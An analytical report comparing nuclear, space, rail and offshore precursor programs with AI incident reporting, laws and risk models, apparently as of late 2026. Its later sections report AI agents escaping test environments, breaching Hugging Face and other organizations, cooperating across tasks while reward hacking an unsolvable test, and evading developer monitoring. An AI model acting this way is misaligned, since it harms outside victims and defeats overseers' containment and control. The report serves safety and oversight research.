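The estimated core damage frequency for the United States from 1980 onward was about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. For northern and western Europe and Canada, over their whole operating history, it was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The American figure is close to the average in the individual plant examinations, but this agreement is weak evidence that the plants' models are complete. The figure for Europe and Canada is less reliable because each rating covers events with a wide range of possible scores.

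Researchers later used the database to analyze some 1,250 events. This approach allows comparisons between countries that don't publish plant models, and it can include events that a particular PRA would have missed. But a severity rating isn't based on a list of accident sequences, so rating an event can't show that a sequence is missing.

Wheatley and colleagues proposed an intermediate method that would use simplified models of two or three common reactor designs, built from broad functions such as shutting down the reactor and removing heat. Analysts could apply these models to more than 100 precursors and then check whether the plants' full PRAs contained the same sequences, which would address completeness directly. However, the first models would exclude internal fires, internal floods and external hazards, where American experience suggests that plant models often have gaps.

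### NASA's search for unfamiliar failure mechanisms

NASA adapted the NRC's method for a different purpose. A new spacecraft has much less operating history than a fleet of reactors, so its risk model is more likely to omit important causes. Everett and Dezfuli argue in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that PRAs systematically underestimate the chance of losing a crew because the calculation assumes that the list of causes is complete. The known causes may be only a small fraction of the total, especially for a new system.

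*An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* treats a discrepancy between the risk model and an observed anomaly as the leading indication of an underappreciated risk. NASA's analysts look for anomalies that the model represents badly, whereas the NRC's analysts extend a model to score an event.

*Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process* describes a pilot on the Space Shuttle, for which Maggio, Groen and colleagues brought together engineers, risk analysts and people who had dealt with Shuttle anomalies during flight. The group met for three sessions of about three days each, beginning in November 2007. The first session used reports on two of the Shuttle's propulsion systems. The second covered about half of the 125 anomalies recorded on four flights in 2005 and 2006, and the third covered flights in 2007.

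For each anomaly, the team tried to identify the physical mechanism behind it. The team then defined a more serious failure that the mechanism might cause, and made two judgments:

- how likely the mechanism was to cause that failure;
- how likely the failure was to have severe consequences.

The two judgments together gave an index of how serious the problem could be. If corrosion made a valve slow to close, for example, the team would judge how likely the corrosion was to jam the valve completely, and then how likely a jammed valve was to endanger the vehicle. The index was a grade based on expert judgment rather than a calculated probability like the NRC's.

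The team also asked whether the same mechanism could act elsewhere on the spacecraft or in a more severe form. In the example, engineers would look for other valves that might corrode. Maggio and colleagues found that this step would be little more than guesswork when nobody knew the mechanism, and missing information hampered some of their analyses. NRC analysts consider what else could have failed during a particular event, but their score doesn't measure how many other places share the event's cause.

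Two rules helped prevent false reassurance. A team needed at least two types of evidence to call an outcome unlikely. It also could not argue that something would not happen because it had not happened on earlier flights, since that reasoning could lead people to accept a recurring defect as normal.

The team also needed ways to dismiss minor anomalies quickly. It could screen out a failure if enough backup equipment remained and the failure had no potential common cause, could not spread to connected systems and could not damage nearby hardware. A leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel, could fail the last test even if the spacecraft had plenty of fuel left, because the escaping fuel could harm other components. Unlike the NRC's threshold, which depends on a calculated score, this rule requires the team to check directly for connections that a model might have missed.

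On the last day of the first session, the team compared one anomaly with the Shuttle's PRA and found that the PRA did not contain the failure scenario. The modelers had considered it earlier and dropped it as too improbable. The team recommended reconsidering it when NASA next revised the model. The anomaly exposed an omission, but this case doesn't show that the method can find a scenario nobody has imagined.

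The process also depended partly on the PRA. In the second session, the participants debated whether they could skip an anomaly that the PRA already covered. They generally decided to use the PRA's results, where available, to judge how severe the consequences could be. If those results were too optimistic, the anomaly's grade would be too low. NASA (2011) later published a handbook on the process, which uses both analysis and group deliberation to project how anomalies could play out in other circumstances.

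### Weighted counts on railways and offshore platforms

Britain's railway and Norway's offshore oil industry use precursors mainly to monitor changes in risk. The railway's Precursor Indicator Model counts events such as trains passing red signals, track faults and problems at level crossings. Each type has a weight from the Safety Risk Model, a national set of fault trees and event trees that estimates how much harm different accidents cause. In Norway, the offshore safety regulator's risk-level project counts events such as gas leaks, losses of well control and ships on a collision course with a platform. It weights each type of event by the number of deaths it could be expected to cause.

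The basic calculation in both programs is

index = sum of (number of events of each type × weight for that type) / exposure,

where exposure is a measure of activity such as train miles or hours worked.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a railway has 300 trains pass red signals in a year, with an average expected harm of 0.002 deaths each, and ten serious track faults, with an average of 0.03. The expected harm is

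300 × 0.002 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.9 deaths.

Now suppose a new kind of signaling fault occurs five times and its true weight is 0.1. The five faults should add 0.5 deaths to the total. If the index has no category for them, they add nothing, and the index misses more than a third of the risk. If an analyst puts them in an existing category with a weight of 0.002, they add only 0.01.

These indexes are useful for problems that people already understand. The calculated risk from trains passing red signals fell sharply in the early 2000s, as the British railway installed equipment that brakes such trains automatically. In Norway, the number of larger gas and oil leaks fell by more than half between the early 2000s and 2007, during an industry campaign to reduce them. But neither fall shows whether the risk changed for types of accident that the indexes do not count. The Norwegian project partly compensates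 by collecting other evidence, including tests of safety equipment and surveys of offshore workers.

### How wide should the definition be?

The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) considers a problem common to all these programs, which is how broadly to define a precursor. A broad definition catches more of the real warnings than a narrow one, but it also produces many false alarms, which take up analysts' time and can lead people to ignore the system.

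Suppose an industry files 1,000 reports a year, of which ten contain an important warning. A wide definition of a precursor might select 200 reports, including nine of those ten, while a narrow one might select 20, including four. Analysts would study about 22 reports for every warning they found under the wide definition, compared with five under the narrow one. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what the five additional warnings could prevent.

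The American program began using a threshold of 10⁻⁶ with the events of 1987. Applied to the events of 1984 to 1986, that threshold would have removed more than a third of the precursors but almost none of the calculated risk. The program listed 145 precursors for those years, including some with scores below 10⁻⁹, and 53 of them scored below 10⁻⁶. Going by the score ranges that Sattison gives, those 53 together added at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵. A single event in 1985 scored at least 10⁻², or 500 times as much.

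This is a good case for the threshold if the program is meant to rank events, but a weaker one if it is meant to test the model, because a sequence missing from the model can itself keep an event's score low. Lowering the threshold helps only a little. Finland's regulator puts events in its most significant class at 10⁻⁷ and tracks others down to 10⁻⁸, so it examines events that the NRC would leave out. But if a missing sequence makes an event's score a thousand times too low, the event will still look minor on the longer list.

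A better solution is for the program to keep a high threshold for deciding which events get a detailed calculation, and separately record every event that the model did not contain, whatever its score. GRS's recommendation and NASA's method both lend some support to this approach. The extra work should be manageable for the American program, whose reviewers now read only 100 to 200 reports a year in full. However, someone would have to compare the selected events with each plant's own PRA.

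Neither test works on events that nobody reports. American nuclear operators have a legal duty to report, the NRC has inspectors at every plant, and the penalties are severe. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". Programs in other industries depend on different reporting systems:

| Program | Reporting duty | Model | Exposure measure | Treatment of events that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
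| United States, NRC | Operators must report specified events by law | NRC model of each plant | Reactor-years; faults usually count for at most one year | Analysts extend the model; the NRC published lists of unmodeled precursors in 2004 and 2005 |
| Germany, GRS | Operators had to report specified events | Generic models first, then more detailed analysis | Full duration of each fault | GRS recommended extending the model or making a trial calculation, whatever the score |
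| Switzerland | Operators must report events and score them | Operator's own PRA | One year of plant operation | Operators can correct their own PRAs |
| ETH Zurich database | None of its own | None; severity ratings converted to scores outside the United States | Reactor-years | No list of sequences against which to compare an event |
| NASA, Shuttle pilot | Internal anomaly reports | Expert grading, with the Shuttle PRA where it applied | None; the team graded each anomaly separately | The team treated a gap as a warning and could recommend changing the PRA |
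| British railway | Industry rules require companies to report | National Safety Risk Model | Train miles | Modelers must add a category and a weight |
| Norwegian offshore industry | Companies must report to the regulator | Weights for each type of event | Hours worked | Analysts must add a category and a weight |

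## What AI incident reports record

The American precursor program works mainly from licensee event reports (LERs), which have five useful properties:

- Operators must file them by law, within 60 days.
- The reporting rules specify which events count, and they include many events that harmed nobody.
- Each report gives a technical account of what failed and in what order.
- The NRC knows how many reactor-years of operation the reports cover.
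- The NRC's analysts don't work for the operators, and they can ask a plant for more information and reach their own result.

LERs sometimes lack some of the five properties, as the 1977 Davis-Besse report did. Reports about AI systems come from public collections, a few new laws and developers' own announcements. In late 2026 none of these sources had all five properties, and exposure was the hardest to find.

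### Public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is one of the best-known public collections of AI incident reports. Its founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where incident reporting had helped make flying much safer. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that members of the public submit incidents and editors review them. Most submissions come from news articles. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar collection called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which groups news articles into incidents.

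Both collections accept near misses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes their definitions. The AIID covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The AIM separates incidents, which led to harm, from hazards, which "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and users can filter for either.

The share of entries that describe failures without harm is harder to determine. The AIID's basic record puts "harmed or nearly harmed parties" in a single field. An optional set of labels distinguishes harm that happened from harm that could have happened, but someone has to apply it to each entry. Filtering the AIM would give a count of hazards, but that count would depend heavily on what journalists chose to cover. If an AI agent almost deletes a hospital's records and a nurse stops it, there may be no article. A low share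 of near misses in either collection would therefore be poor evidence that near misses are rare.

Incident counts have a similar problem. The AIM groups articles within a four-day window, but newspapers often return to an incident months or years later. If articles about one failure appear on day 1, day 3, day 40 and a year later, the AIM could list three incidents.

The entries also contain little technical detail. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) compares the AIID with another collection, AIAAIC. The AIID records a title, description, date, developer, deployer and affected parties. AIAAIC adds the system's name, technology and purpose, but has no field for affected parties. Neither has the structured fields for causes and context that a thorough analysis would need.

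A precursor analyst would want to know what started the event, which safeguards failed and which held. In the hospital example, that means the instruction the agent received, the permissions it had, and whether any automatic check should have stopped it before the nurse did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies activity logs and details of the system and its tools as the key evidence, and points out that collections based on news articles don't contain it.

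*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a newer collection that comes closer to what a precursor program needs. Every record must describe how the agent failed, and any field without evidence is marked as missing. The registry also compares each record with a published list of security weaknesses in AI agents and marks the records that fall outside it. These marked records resemble the NRC's lists of unmodeled precursors, although they are compared with a general list of weaknesses rather than the risk model of the system that failed. The registry can still include only disclosed incidents.

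The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* also tries to standardize what reports contain by offering countries a shared template. The OECD started with 88 possible criteria and cut them to 29, seven of which are mandatory. A report that uses the template must include those seven, but the template doesn't oblige any company to file a report.

Researchers use these collections to build lists of AI risks. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) mentions one list of privacy risks based on 321 incidents and another of system failures based on 283, and warns about reporting bias. Despite this bias, a single well-described incident can show that a risk model leaves out a failure, but estimating how often that failure happens requires a much more complete record.

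### What the laws require

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. The laws differ mainly in whom they cover and how soon developers must report.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Article 73 requires none |
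| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office | Article 55 requires none |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorized access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymized totals each year from 2027 |
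| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Anonymized totals each year from 2028 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in the safety parts of machines. After an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. That rule would have preserved the evidence in the German case of the missing fire seals.

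Under the Act's definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious only if it led to harm, so a failure that someone caught in time does not count.

Article 73 also has little practical effect yet, because it appears to have few if any systems to apply to until the EU AI Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed those rules. The Act's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but the classification rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas.

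The Act's separate duty for the most capable general-purpose models is more useful for a precursor program. Companies must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), within five days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They must then update the report every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. A draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, also committed developers to describe the chain of events as far as they could reconstruct it and to analyze the root cause. Of all the AI reporting duties, this comes closest to requiring the kind of technical account found in an LER.

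California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
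- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under the first heading, a developer has no duty to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been hurt. A nuclear reporting law with the same injury requirement would have left out the events at Davis-Besse in 2002 and Wolf Creek in 1994, because they injured nobody.

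Only the deception category can include a near miss, because it requires no actual harm. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, nevertheless describes the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. The category is still narrow, since the developer has to judge both that the model was being deceptive and that the deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe. It also excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behavior.

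That exclusion can be hard to apply. KQED describes a test in April in which a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off system and send a message. The model did so, then built a multistep route to the wider internet. The test was designed to elicit the escape, but it is less clear whether it was also designed to elicit the later steps, which are the more interesting evidence for anyone checking a risk model.

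Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, that state officials said the July 2026 hack of the Hugging Face platform by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold. According to the article, the law also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. An AI agent can break into another company's computers without killing anyone or deceiving its own developer.

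A California report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could meet these requirements without saying which safeguards failed. The public can't read the reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that officials may pass them to legislators and the governor, but that companies' trade secrets may be removed first. The public will see only anonymized totals, which are of little use for testing whether a risk model is complete, because an analyst needs the account of an event to check whether the model contains it.

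New York has copied California's trigger, so its law has the same gap. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* starts the 72-hour period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to CIO Dive.

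The two states have different ways to correct the trigger. California's Department of Technology must review each year how the law defines a frontier model and its developer, but the review doesn't have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the law in its annual report.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Much of what the public knows about AI near misses comes from companies that had no clear legal duty to publish it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 had also published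 a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

This is useful evidence about risk models. An assessment of these tests might have assumed a closed environment and considered what a model could do inside it. The misconfiguration made that assumption false, much as miscalibrated instruments at Oconee made the plant's emergency procedure unworkable. But Anthropic decided whether to disclose the incident, when, and in how much detail.

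OpenAI's incidents became public in several ways. Hugging Face, the victim of the July hack, disclosed it. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI's own monitoring caught another case on 20 September, when an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours.

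That allegation comes from a lawsuit the attorney general filed on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes the complaint, which also mentions incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and the software repository RubyGems. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the attorney general also said the company had failed to give detailed information on dozens of the incidents.

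No court has tested these claims, and the figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

If the figures are right, outsiders could see only about a third of the known incidents. That affects how well they could check a risk model. Suppose that there were exactly 80 incidents and that the 27 public ones were a random sample. A kind of failure that happened once would have a 66 per cent chance of being absent from the public list:

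53/80 ≈ 0.66.

For a kind that happened three times, the chance would be

53/80 × 52/79 × 51/78 ≈ 0.29.

The public sample was almost certainly not random. A company is more likely to disclose an incident if the victim has noticed it or a reporter has asked about it, so failures that stayed inside the company's own systems are probably underrepresented.

Disclosure dates are also a poor guide to how often incidents happen. Several cases at other companies became known only after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face hack. Companies may have started looking harder or found it easier to admit a problem that a competitor had already admitted. The NRC's precursor count similarly rose when its staff widened their search.

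METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research groups, published a report on the Hugging Face hack in August, but they could do so only because OpenAI gave them access. SB 53 does not require developers to hire outside auditors. Hugging Face, the victim, also reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which provided some of the technical detail that analysts would normally have to get from the operator.

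### Who knows the exposure

Whether eighty incidents is a high number depends on how many test runs OpenAI's agents completed. It would be one incident in 125 runs if they had completed 10,000, and one in 125,000 if they had completed 10 million. Which is closer can't be determined from the complaint's totals.

The absence of an incident is equally hard to interpret, because an analyst can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing the number of runs. If a particular failure has never occurred in 10,000 independent runs, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about one in 3,300. After 10 million runs without the failure, the limit is about one in 3.3 million.

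AI developers and the companies that host their models have the best information about exposure, because they can count sessions, hours and actions in their own logs. But they may not see every incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that although many of these companies already monitor their systems, the effects of an agent's actions further downstream could be invisible to them. The victim of a hack may know exactly what happened on its own servers but not how many other agents were running that day. Calculating the incident rate would require information from both the companies and the victims.

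There is no public AI equivalent of the reactor-year count, and the reporting laws do little to bring together the information needed for one. Incident reports in California and New York don't have to include the amount of use, nor do reports under Article 73. Large developers must send both states regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the laws don't require these summaries to include hours or numbers of runs.

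Even a complete count would need to be broken down. Ninety-five reactors of a few similar designs have more in common than an agent filling in a spreadsheet and an agent with hacking tools, internet access and reduced safeguards. A useful record would separate testing from ordinary use and list the model, its tools and its permissions. Data collection would also have to start again, at least partly, when a new model replaced the old one. A leading AI model may be out of date within a year, whereas reactors run for decades, so operating experience from ten years ago can still be relevant to them.

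### Proposals for near-miss reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group prepared for the governor before SB 53, recommended a reporting system for adverse events. It noted that such systems in other fields collect reports of near misses and equipment faults as well as harm. One example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. SB 53 made reporting mandatory but left out most near misses.

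In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) favor combining mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports, and reports from citizens, all containing a standard set of information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It treats the kind of event, whether the risk has led to harm, and whether reporting is compulsory as separate choices. A government could therefore require reports of injuries and invite confidential reports of near misses.

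*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also treats these questions separately, with one criterion for whether a government legally requires incident reporting and another for whether reporting explicitly covers near misses or precursors of major risks. California clearly meets the first criterion, but its deception category is at best a small step toward the second.

Companies have reasons to resist wider reporting. One is liability, since a report of a near miss can become evidence in a lawsuit. California's complaint relies partly on what OpenAI told investigators. The fines it seeks are small for a company of this size, at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be

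80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

An order to change how the company tests its models could cost much more, as could the damage to its reputation.

In aviation, confidential reports go to an organization that does not punish airlines or pilots. The nuclear industry relies on compulsory reports backed by inspectors. California has neither arrangement for AI near misses. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A confidential channel would probably produce more reports of near misses, but officials would still need a way to check whether companies were reporting serious harm.

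Another objection is about security: a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack, especially before the affected companies have fixed the weakness. This is a good reason to delay publication or restrict who can read the full report, but a weak reason not to collect one. The US government already runs a platform through which researchers can tell agencies about vulnerabilities in their computer systems.

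The volume of reports could be a bigger problem. If a company ran a million agent sessions a day and one in 1,000 produced an alert, it would have 365,000 alerts a year, compared with 165 LERs from the whole American nuclear industry in 2024. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes filters to select the informative reports and remove spurious ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, likewise treats sorting incident information as one of California's early decisions.

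A filter based on known kinds of failure would remove some of the reports that matter most for completeness. Reviewers can guard against this by checking a random sample of what the filter rejects, much as the first precursor analysts checked a tenth of their abstracts. If reviewers read one in 1,000 of the rejected alerts in this example, they would read about 365 a year, which is manageable. They would probably still miss a failure that appeared in only a few alerts.

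The remaining objection is commercial secrecy, because activity logs can reveal how a company builds its systems or what its customers do with them. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that if all the detailed reports stay inside the developer, outsiders can't analyze them or hold the company to account. An independent analyst could read the logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish a shorter account of the failure, including whether the developer's risk assessment had included that failure. The developer could object to publishing particular technical details without keeping that finding secret.

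## Placing an AI incident in a risk model

Every plant had its own risk model, so NRC staff could look for a precursor in the model of the plant where it happened. Most AI developers have published nothing comparable. Their safety frameworks typically name a dangerous capability and the safeguards the developer will add if an AI model reaches it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) objects that this approach never measures the risk itself. The approach also rules out checking whether an incident was left out, as the NRC could, because a capability threshold lists no accident sequences.

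A few researchers have published AI risk models that do list sequences, or methods for finding them, so we can try the check on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

### Three published approaches

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the research organization SaferAI, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack in which people use AI. Each of their models has the same form:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

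As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI lets each group attempt 14 attacks a year and succeed 3 per cent of the time, the expected loss rises to $21 million.

To estimate the chance of success, the team divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as gaining entry, moving through a network and taking data out. In the model, the attacker must succeed at every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, just as a PRA multiplies probabilities along a chain of failures.

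The team estimated the risk without AI from historical data and case studies, and security experts reviewed the figures. It then measured AI capability by scores on two hacking benchmarks and asked how a given score would change each number in the model. Nine human experts answered for one of the nine attacks. To cover all nine, the team used language models instructed to act as experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. The simulated experts tended to predict less benefit to attackers than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

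Their choice of attacks matters more for completeness. They favored kinds of attack that were common in historical data, and dropped combinations of attacker and target that looked unrealistic. This is a sensible way to get nine manageable models, but it selects against anything that has never happened. Every scenario also begins with a human attacker, ranging from a hobbyist to a national intelligence service.

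In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula to compare companies' capability thresholds, adding a factor for how widely a company releases its AI model. Their inputs are illustrative values they chose themselves, and even the starting point is uncertain. They put the damage from cybercrime at $500 billion a year (90 per cent range $100 billion to $1 trillion), whereas the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They find too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. They model attack sequences only for cases where AI helps a person cause harm. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching the pace of progress instead.

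The third approach, described in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), adapts PRA as a whole. An assessor starts from a taxonomy of what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it can act on. The assessor traces how each of these could lead to harm and gives each path a likelihood band and a severity band. The bands can be as wide as a factor of ten, because the data would not support finer ones. The evidence may come from tests, earlier deployments or expert opinion, and the assessor must write down every assumption. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. The method is a procedure for building risk models, so only a completed assessment can leave an incident out.

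*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, cites both *Toward Quantitative Modeling* and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Murray and colleagues expect cyber risk models to need constant updating, and sometimes replacement, because attackers and defenders keep changing what they do. None of the three appears to have a published revision made in response to an incident.

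### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could exploit software flaws. For such tests it switches off some of the safeguards in its products, so that the results show what an AI model can do without them. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the other protections it relied on:

| Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents could not reach the open internet | Failed in May and again in July |
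| Agents in separate tests could not communicate | Failed in May and again in July |
| Agents had limited permissions on shared systems | Failed in June and again in July |
| Monitoring would alert staff, who would stop a dangerous test | An alert on 27 June did not lead staff to stop the test; the alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July |

AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to pass a test that included unsolvable tasks, and searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

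OpenAI's barriers did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face, the victim, cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which in a precursor program's terms was the last barrier that worked. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

Murray and colleagues' nine cyber models of 2025 are the best target for a trial, because they came out seven months before the attack. Each part of the incident can be classified as modeled if the risk model contains it, as a new failure mode in a modeled class if the model contains that general kind of event but not the way it came about, and as absent otherwise.

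| Part of the incident | Nearest place in the nine models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used exposed credentials, entered a network, moved through it and took data | Steps in several of the models | Modeled |
| The developer noticed late | Evading the victim's defenses is a step in some models, but the developer's own monitoring is not | Modeled class, new failure mode |
| The attack began in a developer's test, and no person intended it | None, since every scenario begins with a human attacker | Absent |
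| Agents on separate tasks began to share findings and divide the work | None; a human group counts as one attacker from the start | Absent |

The models lack the initiating event, so the incident as a whole counts as absent, even though they include most of its later steps. Several of the NRC's unmodeled precursors had the same pattern. At Point Beach, for example, the risk model included the pumps, the valves and the loss of instrument air, but not how one led to another.

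An analyst who wanted a better result could treat the 700 agents as a single well-organized attacker and fit them into the model of a sophisticated espionage campaign. That would repeat the weakness of the broad event trees of 1982, which could fit almost any event after it had happened.

Murray and colleagues designed the nine models to cover misuse by people, so an accident in a developer's laboratory was outside their scope, much as an event during shutdown was outside the scope of the Wolf Creek model. The omission is therefore not a criticism of how well they modeled misuse. But a developer that relied on published cyber models to decide what could go wrong in its tests would not have found this kind of accident in them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has the same gap. It is dated 20 July 2026, one day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident.

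Wisakanto and colleagues had warned more than a year earlier that interactions between AI systems can create risks that are hard to predict by studying each system alone. An assessor using their method might have listed agents acting together as a hazard. But listing a hazard can be very different from including it in a risk calculation.

Suppose that an attack needs two discoveries, and that each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of making each of them. If the agents work alone, a single agent has to make both. The chance that any of them does is

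1,200 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.0012.

If the agents share what they find, one can make the first discovery and another the second. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 makes a given discovery is about 0.70, so the chance that the group makes both is

0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.49,

or about 400 times higher. A risk model that multiplies the steps for one agent and then counts agents will get the first answer.

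### A model built after the attack

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, September 2026) presents a risk model based on the incident. In the model, an incident occurs only if five things happen: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, gets out of its test environment, obtains usable access to another system, keeps that access long enough to act, and escapes detection. The probability of each stage depends on factors such as the agent's capability and the strength of the controls. With weak controls and every factor at its average, the five probabilities are roughly 0.36, 0.53, 0.46, 0.32 and 0.75, which multiply to about 2 per cent.

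In 100,000 simulated runs, weak controls led to an incident 2.5 per cent of the time, and strong controls at every layer reduced this to 0.3 per cent. Ozer and colleagues assumed the probabilities behind these figures rather than estimating them from data, and they say the results are useful only for comparing designs. They also varied every coefficient by up to 25 per cent, 300 times, and strong controls at every layer came out best each time. This was almost bound to happen, because in their equations a weaker control always raises the probability of a stage, and changing a positive coefficient by up to a quarter leaves it positive.

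The five stages describe one agent. Ozer and colleagues recount how the agents communicated and recommend preventing it, but their model has no stage for cooperation and treats each run as independent. The earlier cyber models also left out cooperation, but Ozer and colleagues wrote theirs with the incident in mind. They acknowledge that a single misconfiguration could weaken several controls at once, which their equations do not allow for.

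### Assumptions that a developer can monitor

An incident can also be mapped onto a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers have drafted safety cases for specific AI risks, such as misuse, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the nine cyber models, cites several. Anthropic has published related documents, including a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites.

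Every safety case rests on assumptions, and a developer can monitor many of them while the system is running. For example, a developer might argue that agents in a test environment cannot harm outsiders because they have no route to the internet, cannot communicate with each other, and will trigger an alert that leads someone to stop the test. For each assumption, the developer would decide in advance what evidence would show it to be false and what would then have to happen. An event that breaks an assumption does not fit the safety case, and the developer can identify it without estimating any probabilities.

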